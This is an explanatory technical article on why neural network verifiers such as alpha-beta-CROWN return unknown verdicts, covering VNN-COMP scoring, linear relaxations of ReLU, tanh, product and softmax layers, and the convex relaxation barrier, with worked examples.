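# Why neural network verifiers return unknown verdicts

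## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a set, whereas ordinary testing runs the network on a finite sample. The set is usually infinite, such as all images within a small distance of one photograph or all relative positions and speeds of two aircraft. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a property (or specification), which consists of the set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. A run may end with a proof that the property is true, or with a counterexample, an allowed input for which the condition fails. Often it ends with neither, and the verifier prints "unknown", "timeout" or an error message.

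A run that ends without a proof or a counterexample has an unknown verdict, whatever word the tool prints. This can happen for several unrelated reasons. The tool's estimate of what the network can output may be too coarse. The tool may run out of time or memory. Its search may reach a case that it can neither settle nor usefully divide, or the network may contain a layer that the tool cannot process. A longer run or a bigger machine helps with some of these problems but not others.

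### The query

In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition among verifiers, each question is called an instance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. A typical instance takes a classifier of handwritten digits, one image and a small number ε. The question is whether the classifier gives the same digit for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε.

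The timeout matters as much as the other parts. One of the oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons with the ReLU activation function, max(0, z). When researchers first checked these networks, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 each of the benchmark's 186 queries had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all of them. The early tools would have left some of the same queries unknown under that limit.

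### The margin and its two bounds

Verifiers compute with numbers, so they express an output condition, which is a logical statement, as a margin. The margin is a number computed from the network's output that is non-negative exactly when the condition holds. For a classifier that should choose class y, it is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes. If a network scores an image of a stop sign 4.1 for "stop sign", 3.2 for "yield" and 0.5 for "speed limit", the margin is 0.9. The joint margin of several conditions is the smallest of their individual margins if they are joined by "and", and the largest if they are joined by "or".

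The property is true if the margin's minimum over all allowed inputs, m\*, is at least zero. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) requires a strictly positive minimum, so a tie between two classes counts as a failure. The two conventions differ only when m\* is exactly zero.

Computing m\* exactly is generally intractable because a network's margin is a non-convex function with many local minima. Verifiers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on m\*, which are easier to obtain.

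The upper bound, U, is the lowest margin found by running the network on allowed inputs. The margin at any allowed input is at least m\*, so a single run already gives an upper bound on m\*. An attack, which is a search for inputs with a low margin, gives a better one.

The tool gets the lower one, L, from a relaxation. It replaces the network with a simpler function that lies below the margin everywhere in the region, and minimises that function instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this when the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The simpler function is linear, a·x + b, so the tool can find its minimum over the box without a search, by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative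 one. For example, if there are two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the linear function is 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.4, then L = −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.3.

If L is at least zero, then so is m\*, and the tool has a proof. If U is negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample. In the example, suppose the best attack reaches a margin of 0.25. Then m\* lies between −0.3 and 0.25. Because that interval contains zero, the query remains undecided until L rises to at least zero or U falls below zero.

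### From loading the files to branch and bound

Most verifiers work through a similar series of stages, from cheap to expensive, and stop as soon as one of them settles the query.

A verifier takes as input a network in ONNX and a property in VNN-LIB, the standard file formats for each. ONNX stores the network as a graph of operators, which are single operations such as a convolution or a reshape. A tool that relies on bounds needs a rule for bounding each operator in the graph. If a rule is missing, or if the tool cannot parse the property, the run can end before any analysis of the network. Tools vary considerably in what they support. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, so far handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations.

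The tool then attacks the network using projected gradient descent (PGD). In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, it starts from a large batch of allowed inputs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the margin, projecting it back into the region after every step. The run ends with a counterexample if any input produces a negative margin. A failed attack leaves U at or above zero, but a counterexample may still exist. The 26 networks in *SoundnessBench* (2024) contain 206 planted counterexamples and were trained so that attacks of this kind are unlikely to find them.

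The tool then computes a quick lower bound by bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the layers. One pass takes about as much computation as one gradient. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates the total work as K·M, where M is the number of weights and K is the number of passes, usually a small constant. The root bound is the value of L before any splitting. It may be negative even when the property is true. On a large network, the intermediate results may not fit in memory.

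If the root bound L is negative, a tool can try to raise it by adjusting the free parameters in the linear bounds with gradient ascent, a method called α-CROWN. L may still level off below zero. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered in the 2026 competition, runs a PGD attack, then computes the plain bound, then the optimised one, and returns "unknown" if none of these decides the instance. It decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

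α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound, which splits the open problem into subproblems and bounds each one again. The tool can cut the input region in two, or it can pick an unstable neuron and treat the two signs of its input as separate cases. A ReLU neuron is unstable if the computed bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative within the region. The tool discards subproblems with a non-negative lower bound and splits the rest further. The lower bound for the whole query is the smallest one among the subproblems. Li and colleagues also run a finer attack inside each piece, since a counterexample may be easier to find in a small region. Once no subproblems are left, the property is true. Before then, the tool may run out of time, the list of open subproblems may outgrow the memory, or a subproblem may stay undecided with nothing left to split.

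NNV, from Vanderbilt University, samples a fixed number of inputs instead of running the gradient attack. It then tries a coarse approximation of the set of possible outputs, then a finer one, and then an exact computation where possible, until one succeeds or time runs out.

### Sound, complete and still undecided

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Relaxation gives soundness by construction, bugs and rounding errors aside, because L can never exceed m\*. A poor relaxation therefore only reduces the number of properties the verifier can prove. A tool that only samples inputs lacks this guarantee. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled and locally optimised inputs, and the true range may be wider. Its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence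 but unsound". Tools like this can return fewer unknown verdicts than a sound verifier because they accept some properties without a sound proof.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. In their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, say it is complete for ReLU networks. This is possible because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so a verifier can split the problem into finitely many cases, each fixing the sign of every unstable neuron's input. The network is linear within each case, so linear programming can settle the case exactly.

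Some queries do not finish because the number of cases can reach 2ᵏ for k unstable neurons, which is about 10¹⁵ when k is 50. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that any complete verifier for ReLU networks must, in the worst case, do an amount of computation exponential in the number of neurons it has to resolve. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

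So everyone sets a limit, which removes the guarantee of an answer. The developers of NeVer2, a verifier from the University of Genova and partner universities, say in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, that their algorithm is complete as designed but becomes incomplete with a timeout or a cap on search depth. A time limit has the same effect on any complete method. How often queries reach the limit depends on the network. The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* allowed α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. About 1% of instances timed out for each of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), 1.6% for traffic signs (GTSRB), and 5% for TaxiNet, a network for aircraft taxiing.

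Queries with known answers show why an unknown verdict alone is not enough to conclude that a property is probably true, even though the attack found no counterexample.

Troxell and colleagues built 225 robustness queries, each with an analytic proof that the property holds, and gave five verifiers 600 seconds per query. In one family of 14 queries, PyRAT proved every property, in 21 seconds on average. NeuralSAT proved 6, the solver-based verifier Marabou proved 2, and nnenum could not process the networks.

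A verifier can also return unknown when the property is false but the counterexample is hidden. The 2026 competition included 60 instances in the style of *SoundnessBench*. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved 14 of them and left 46 open, while α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples that the organisers accepted on 45 instances of the same benchmark. Whether unknown verdicts more often involve true or false properties depends on who assembled the queries.

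### How VNN-COMP runs and scores

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The 2026 edition compared 13 tools on 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks. Teams submit scripts that install and run their tool without human help, and the organisers run everything on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machine types of equal cost:

| Processor cores (virtual) | Main memory | Graphics processor |
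|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 GB | none |
| 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |

Hardware that costs the same can have different amounts of memory. A tool that keeps its computation on the graphics processor can use at most 24 GB.

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the timeout for each instance. The timeouts may total at most six hours per benchmark, so a proposer can have six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. The limits are often short. For example, safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification queries, allows 20 seconds per query. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust the timeouts for it. A correct verdict scores the same whether the tool returns it instantly or just before the timeout.

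A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong verdict incurs a 150-point penalty. A timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown" scores 0. The organisers then rescale each benchmark's totals so that the best tool has 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

This scoring makes "unknown" the sensible verdict when the answer is in doubt. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. On safeNLP in 2026, NeuralSAT returned 963 correct verdicts and 86 wrong ones, for a score of −3,270. It would have scored 9,630 if it had returned "unknown" on those 86.

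For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that the organisers can check. Since 2026 the input has had to lie exactly inside the allowed region. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside it, so a proof and a "counterexample" for the same instance could in principle both count as correct. Outputs still have a tolerance of 0.0001. If the violation appears only within that tolerance, the tool that reported it gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

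All unknown verdicts score the same, and the published tables don't distinguish them either. In the table of individual instances, Ladner and colleagues give a running time for each solved case, a red cross for a penalty and a dash for an unsolved case. The dash is the same whether a tool ran out of time, ran out of memory or could not load the network. Bright also has dashes for the NN4Sys benchmark, which its team did not enter. Readers therefore cannot tell from the competition report why a particular instance went unsolved. The organisers publish each tool's result files separately.

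## How linear bounds on activations lose precision

The root bound of a true property can be negative because the verifier encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines, and the enclosed area includes outputs that the network never produces. A proof has to cover those outputs too, and some may violate the property.

### Intervals, triangles and CROWN

A ReLU neuron with input z outputs y = max(0, z), and the verifier first proves that z lies between two bounds, l and u. If l is at least zero, then y = z, and if u is at most zero, then y = 0. In both cases the neuron is linear over this range, so the verifier can represent it exactly. Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, where l is below zero and u is above it.

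The crudest enclosure for y is the interval [0, u]. It does not relate y to z, so it allows y to equal u even when z equals l.

The triangle relaxation keeps part of that link. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three points as corners. Its sides give three constraints:

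- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the three bounds together give the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU taken alone.

At every z, one of the two lower constraints matches the ReLU exactly, so all the error comes from the upper bound. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper line is at −lu/(u − l). This gap is 1 when l = −2 and u = 2, but only about 0.1 when l = −0.1 and u = 2, so a barely unstable neuron adds little error.

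A linear programming solver can apply all three constraints to every neuron, but this is slow for large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method, CROWN. It keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower constraints with one, y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On the paper's larger ReLU networks, this rule certified perturbations 19–26% larger than those certified by Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope.

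With one line on each side, the verifier can work backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output with the neuron's lower line if the weight is positive and with the upper line if the weight is negative. These substitutions can never raise the result, so the bound stays sound. The verifier then writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collects the terms and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain.

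The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first compute l and u for every hidden neuron. It can do this by running the same procedure layer by layer from the first, treating each neuron in turn as the output. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the total time as O(m²n³).

### A true property with a negative root bound

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, and the output

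f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property is f ≤ 2.5, so the margin is 2.5 − f. Because f is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the square. It equals 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, and the property is true.

The two ReLU inputs, z₁ and z₂, both range from −2 to 2. Interval bounds put each of their outputs, y₁ and y₂, between 0 and 2, so f could be as large as 4.

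For the triangle, l = −2 and u = 2 give the upper line y ≤ z/2 + 1. Both outputs have weight −1 in the margin, so CROWN substitutes the upper line for each:

2.5 − y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

In the last step, x₂ cancels because it has opposite signs in z₁ and z₂. The smallest value of 0.5 − x₁ is −0.5, at x₁ = 1, which corresponds to f ≤ 3. The whole improvement from 4 to 3 comes from the cancellation. If the verifier used the same two upper lines but let z₁ and z₂ each reach 2, the bound would be 4 again.

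| Method | Upper bound on f | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 |
| CROWN | 3 | −0.5 |
| Linear program with full triangles | 3 | −0.5 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 |

The smallest margin is 0.5, so no attack can find a lower one. The verifier has a root bound of −0.5, and its best attack finds a margin of 0.5, so it returns "unknown" unless it splits the problem.

The error is easiest to see at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. There z₁ and z₂ are both 1, so both outputs are 1 and f is 2. The upper lines allow each output to be 1.5, for a total of 3. This 1.5 is a weighted average of the ReLU's outputs at the two ends of its range, with a weight of three quarters at z = 2 and one quarter at z = −2. But z₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where z₂ is 0, and z₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where z₁ is 0. The two outputs cannot both be near their maximum, but the relaxation constrains them separately,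 as if the neurons were independent. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, also explains that relaxing a layer neuron by neuron drops the dependencies between its neurons. A constraint on both outputs together, like those Singh, Ganvir and colleagues use in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, can restore the dependency.

Tuning the lower lines by gradient ascent on α can't improve the bound here, because both outputs have negative weights in the margin and α never enters the calculation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Beta-CROWN* that when l and u are fixed, the best α gives the same bound as the linear program with full triangles, which is −0.5 in this example. In a deeper network, a better α can also tighten l and u for later neurons and so lower their upper lines, but in this network l and u are already exact.

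Tuning α does help with a different property of the same network, f ≥ −0.5, which is true because f is never negative. The outputs now have positive weights, so the bound depends on the lower lines. The rule of Zhang and colleagues sets α to 1, since u equals |l|. This gives f ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, so the root bound is −1.5. Setting both α's to 0 gives f ≥ 0, which proves the property. Optimising α is therefore enough here, even though the root bound is lower than the −0.5 for f ≤ 2.5, where optimising α cannot help.

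A single neuron is enough to cause this kind of error. The maximum of two inputs is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is at most 1, but the triangle's upper line for the ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which allows a total of up to 1.5. Rewriting the network does not fix this in general. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs has an exact triangle relaxation on every box of inputs.

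This happens because the triangle bounds y only in terms of z, regardless of which inputs produced z. Here ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, and adding that constraint makes the bound on the maximum exactly 1. The same idea settles the two-neuron example, where adding y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives f ≤ 2. According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the tightest relaxation of a neuron over all its inputs can improve on the triangle by an amount that grows at least linearly with the number of inputs.

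### How the error grows

The loss of precision depends first on the size of the input region. If both inputs of the two-neuron network range from −r to r, the true maximum of f is 2r, while the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3r and interval bounds give 4r. The property f ≤ 2.5 is true up to r = 1.25, but the triangle relaxation proves it only up to about r = 0.83 and interval bounds only up to r = 0.625. For r between about 0.83 and 1.25, the property is true but the triangle relaxation's root bound is negative.

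Both neurons in this network are unstable no matter how small r is. In a trained network, biases usually keep many neurons stable when the region is small. As the region grows, the upper lines of the unstable neurons rise and more neurons become unstable, so the total error can grow faster than the region.

Errors from different neurons also add up, each multiplied by the neuron's weight in the margin. A network that sums 100 copies of the pair, each with its own two inputs, has a true maximum of 200 and a triangle bound of 300. With this bound, a verifier could prove f ≤ 300 but not f ≤ 299, even though f ≤ 299 holds with a margin of 99. In real networks, neurons share inputs and some of the terms cancel, as x₂ did, so the error grows less regularly.

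Errors compound with depth because the verifier uses each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(f − 2.5). Its true input is never above −0.5, so it always outputs 0. But the verifier's bound is only f ≤ 3, which allows inputs up to 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable and allows outputs up to 0.5. The ranges it computes for neurons in the next layer are then too wide, and it wrongly treats some of those neurons as unstable too.

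### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped functions that curve upwards (are convex) for negative z and downwards (are concave) for positive z. Zhang and colleagues bound them with chords, which join the two ends of the curve over [l, u], and tangents, which touch it at one point. If the whole range is positive, the curve lies above its chord and below its tangents, so the chord is the lower bound and a tangent is the upper bound. If the whole range is negative, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound.

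Neither rule works when the range contains zero. The upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point to the right of zero, which the verifier finds by binary search. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. If the range ends before the point where a line would touch the curve, the verifier uses the chord instead.

For tanh between −2 and 2, these two lines are parallel and about 0.40 apart. Between −0.5 and 0.5, they are only 0.019 apart. Over the same two ranges, the largest gap for a ReLU falls from 1 to 0.25. Narrowing the range therefore helps smooth functions much more than ReLUs, at least near zero. But the bounds on a smooth function keep some error over any range of positive width, while the bounds on a ReLU become exact once the sign of its input is fixed.

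Bounding an activation with two lines also loses precision that a convex relaxation could keep. Salman and colleagues show that the boundary of the tightest convex set around tanh includes parts of the tanh curve itself. CROWN cannot use those curved parts because its backward substitution requires straight lines.

### Products of two variables

Some layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention layers do this, and so do many models of physical systems. Let q lie between a and b, and k between c and d. The standard linear bounds on qk, called McCormick bounds, follow from the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. For example, (q − a)(k − c) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives the first of four inequalities:

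- qk ≥ cq + ak − ac
- qk ≥ dq + bk − bd
- qk ≤ cq + bk − bc
- qk ≤ dq + ak − ad

If q and k both range from −1 to 1, these bounds place the product qk between −1 and 1 at q = k = 0, although it is 0 there. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges divides the largest error by four.

That figure applies when the verifier uses both planes on each side. Back-substitution needs a single plane on each side, which gives a looser bound. In the example, the first lower plane, −q − k − 1, gives −3 at q = k = 1, where the true product is 1, so the error is 4. The second lower plane is exact at that point but has an error of 4 at the opposite corner, q = k = −1. Li and colleagues note that any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound.

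*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) always uses the same plane on each side. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of two planes, (1 − α) times one plus α times the other. It either chooses α by a rule like CROWN's or optimises it by gradient descent. Keeping both planes would be tighter still, but the number of combinations grows exponentially as the bounds pass through the network.

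McCormick bounds also do not account for any relation between the two variables. If q and k are the same quantity x, the product is x² and cannot be negative, but both lower planes still allow −1 at x = 0. As in the two-neuron problem, the verifier has a range for each quantity but no information about how they vary together.

### Softmax and attention

An attention layer combines all these errors. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent a text or image as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors called the query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score. Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K for one query into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(sᵢ) by the sum of all K exponentials. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied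 by its weight.

Shi and colleagues bound an attention layer one operation at a time. They use product bounds for the scores, and chords and tangents for the exponentials. They treat the division as a reciprocal followed by a product, and use product bounds again when multiplying the weights by the values. Each step uses the ranges computed in the step before, so errors compound within one attention layer as they do across the layers of a simpler network.

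Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, measured how much precision is lost by bounding softmax step by step. They derived curved bounds on the whole function and took one tangent plane to each, so they made a linear approximation once instead of at every step. On a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, with changes of up to 5/256 per pixel, the step-by-step method certified 30.0% of test images and their best version certified 71.6%. They attribute the difference to accumulated errors. In some of their synthetic tests, the step-by-step upper bound was more than ten times as loose as a constant bound that doesn't depend on the inputs' exact values.

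A verifier that describes the scores only by separate ranges can lose precision even if it handles softmax exactly. Suppose a query has two scores, s₁ and s₂, each between −1 and 1. The first weight is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), which could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88 given only those ranges. If the two scores are always equal, the weight is always 0.5, but the verifier can't deduce this because separate ranges don't record how the scores are related.

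*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two sources of error. It gives a method for finding the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own range. At the minimum, the scores with the smallest coefficients are at the top of their ranges and the others are at the bottom. After sorting the coefficients, the method has to check only K + 1 combinations. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the ranges and coefficients alone.

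They compared this with CROWN on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using correctly classified images of 16 tokens each.

| Largest change per pixel | Certified by CROWN | Certified with exact softmax | Mean lower bound, CROWN | Mean lower bound, exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | −8.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% | −74.5 | −2.1 |

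CROWN's mean lower bound falls sharply as the region grows by a factor of 2.5, and solving softmax exactly prevents most of the drop. At 0.05 the method still fails to certify 74% of the images. Some of these images may have real counterexamples. For the rest, the error must come from loose bounds elsewhere in the network or from relations that the ranges leave out, such as those between scores or between scores and values.

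The number of tokens has a less clear effect, and seems to matter less than how a network uses them. In synthetic tests of the exact method, the average distance between the lower bound and the best attack rose from 0.46 with 4 tokens to 0.54 with 128, and the share of cases certified fell from 18% to zero. But at a pixel change of 0.03, CROWN certified 46.5% of images on a digit classifier with 49 patches, compared with 20.3% on one with 16 larger patches.

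Depth has a much stronger effect. Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and three layers to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For each position in ten reviews, they computed how far the vector representing the word there could move before the verifier could no longer prove that the answer stayed the same. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest real word that changes the answer:

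| Layers | Nearest word that changes the answer | Proved with linear bounds | Proved with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

As layers are added, the distance to the nearest word that changes the network's answer stays about the same, but the distance that linear bounds can prove safe falls from 48% of it to 7%. On a second dataset of film reviews, the share falls from 69% to 29%. These percentages may overstate the error, because a vector that matches no real word could change the answer at a shorter distance. Interval bounds are more clearly imprecise, because the distance they prove safe shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer, while linear bounds prove the same networks safe at much larger distances.

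Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. Averaging the two planes for each product hardly changed the distance they could prove with one layer, but with six layers it increased that distance by a factor of up to 1.8 using the simple rule and up to 3.6 using optimisation. Only the bounds on products had changed, so loose bounds on products can account for most of the distance lost over six layers.

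Both teams also made their transformers easier to verify. Normalisation layers in a standard transformer divide by the standard deviation of their inputs, which would require another reciprocal and product. Shi and colleagues removed the division because it loosens the bounds, and Liu and colleagues left it out of the one- to six-layer networks they trained.

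## How tighter relaxations help and where they stop

A verifier with a negative root bound can spend more time tightening the bound before it splits. With the triangle relaxation, this raises the bound only up to a limit. To raise it further without splitting, the verifier needs constraints on how neurons depend on each other or on the inputs they share, and these take more work to find and use.

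### Optimising the slopes

When l and u are fixed, the best slopes that α-CROWN can find give the same bound as the linear program with full triangles. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor was 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program if l and u are allowed to change. A linear program needs l and u as fixed numbers, because treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. α-CROWN recomputes them at each step, so they tighten as the slopes improve. In one 200-step run that Xu and colleagues plotted, α-CROWN's bound started much looser than the bound from a linear program built on the initial l and u, but soon became tighter. A new linear program built on the improved l and u was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

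This improvement is limited too, because each l and u that α-CROWN computes follows from the triangles in earlier layers and so can't be tighter than the value a linear program would give for that neuron. Once the α's have converged, extra steps don't tighten the bounds. In the two-neuron example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the root bound for f ≤ 2.5 stays at −0.5 however long the optimisation runs.

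### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues measured how much the triangle relaxation can prove when computing time is hardly a concern. They first showed that most fast verifiers of the time, including CROWN, Fast-Lin and interval bounds, solve versions of the same problem. Each keeps the linear layers exact, encloses every activation between a convex lower function and a concave upper one, and minimises the margin under these constraints. The tightest version uses the smallest convex set around each activation, and none of these methods can reach a lower bound above that version's minimum. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

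Some verifiers work with a dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint and turns any choice of multipliers into a lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from one such method is exactly the same as the best bound from the convex relaxation, even though the method starts from the original network with its true activations. The result holds when no input to an activation layer affects more than one output, as with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over non-overlapping windows.

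They then computed the ceiling for real networks. For each image, they worked through the layers in order, solving two linear programs per hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, and then solved one more for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. The networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Some were convolutional, and the fully connected ones had either one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100. The team trained the networks normally, on adversarial examples, or with a relaxation-based bound in the training objective.

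For comparison, they ran a PGD attack, a fast dual method that sets its multipliers by a rule, and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. Their results give the share of images with a proof and the share with a counterexample. The remainder is the share of unknown verdicts, shown here for MNIST networks with two hidden layers:

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Fast dual bound and attack | Exact linear programs and attack | Mixed-integer solver, one hour |
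|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 25.1% | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 55.5% | 45.3% | 28.2% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 18.1% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.1 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0% |

For the first three networks, solving the relaxation exactly lowers the share of unknown verdicts by only about 10 percentage points. In most of the remaining unknown cases, the property holds. On the adversarially trained network, the mixed-integer solver proved the property for at least 27 percentage points more of the images than the linear programs did, but it found counterexamples for only 0.4 points more than the attack did.

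The network with a single hidden layer shows that errors don't have to build up over many layers to cause this. Its l and u are exact, because they are bounds on a linear function over a box. At a pixel change of 0.1, the fast dual bound left 67.5% of images without a proof, the exact linear programs left 60.1%, and the mixed-integer solver left 30.8%. The best α's match the linear program when l and u are fixed, so slope optimisation could have reached 60.1% on this network but no lower.

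Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest pixel change that each method could prove safe, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest change that the attack found to fool the network was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one proved safe. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. For any change size between the two values, a verifier that relies on this relaxation and this attack returns "unknown". If the attack missed smaller changes that fool the network, the ratio overstates how loose the relaxation is.

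Later work greatly reduced the computation required to approach the barrier, since α-CROWN needs only a graphics processor and gradient steps. It also produced several kinds of constraint that go past the barrier.

### Using all of a neuron's inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* overcomes the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It bounds y in terms of all the inputs that make up z, and lists all the linear inequalities that form the tightest relaxation of this kind when each input has its own range.

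In the two-neuron network, the list for y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) contains two upper bounds, y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. The triangle's upper line, y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of the two, so at any input at least one of them is as tight as the triangle or tighter. For y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bounds are y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. A linear program can use all four bounds, but back-substitution uses only one per neuron, so its result depends on which ones are chosen. Choosing x₂ + 1 and 1 − x₂ gives the exact maximum of f, while choosing x₁ + 1 for both neurons gives f ≤ 4, which is worse than the triangle's 3.

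The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with 20 inputs can have about 1.8 million. A verifier can avoid writing them all down by solving the problem with a few of them, looking for the inequality that the solution violates most, adding it and solving again. Each search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

The paper builds two verifiers on this idea, one using linear programming and a faster one using bound propagation. Even the faster one certified more images than the exact linear program with the triangle relaxation at every neuron. The paper describes the extra computation as modest.

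### Joint constraints on several neurons

A verifier can also constrain the outputs of several neurons together. In the two-neuron network, the useful constraint is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1.

To derive it, note that each ReLU contributes either zero or its input, whichever is larger. The sum is therefore the largest of four expressions: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of them exceeds x₁ + 1 on the square:

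- 0 ≤ x₁ + 1, because x₁ ≥ −1
- x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, because x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ − x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, because x₂ ≥ −1
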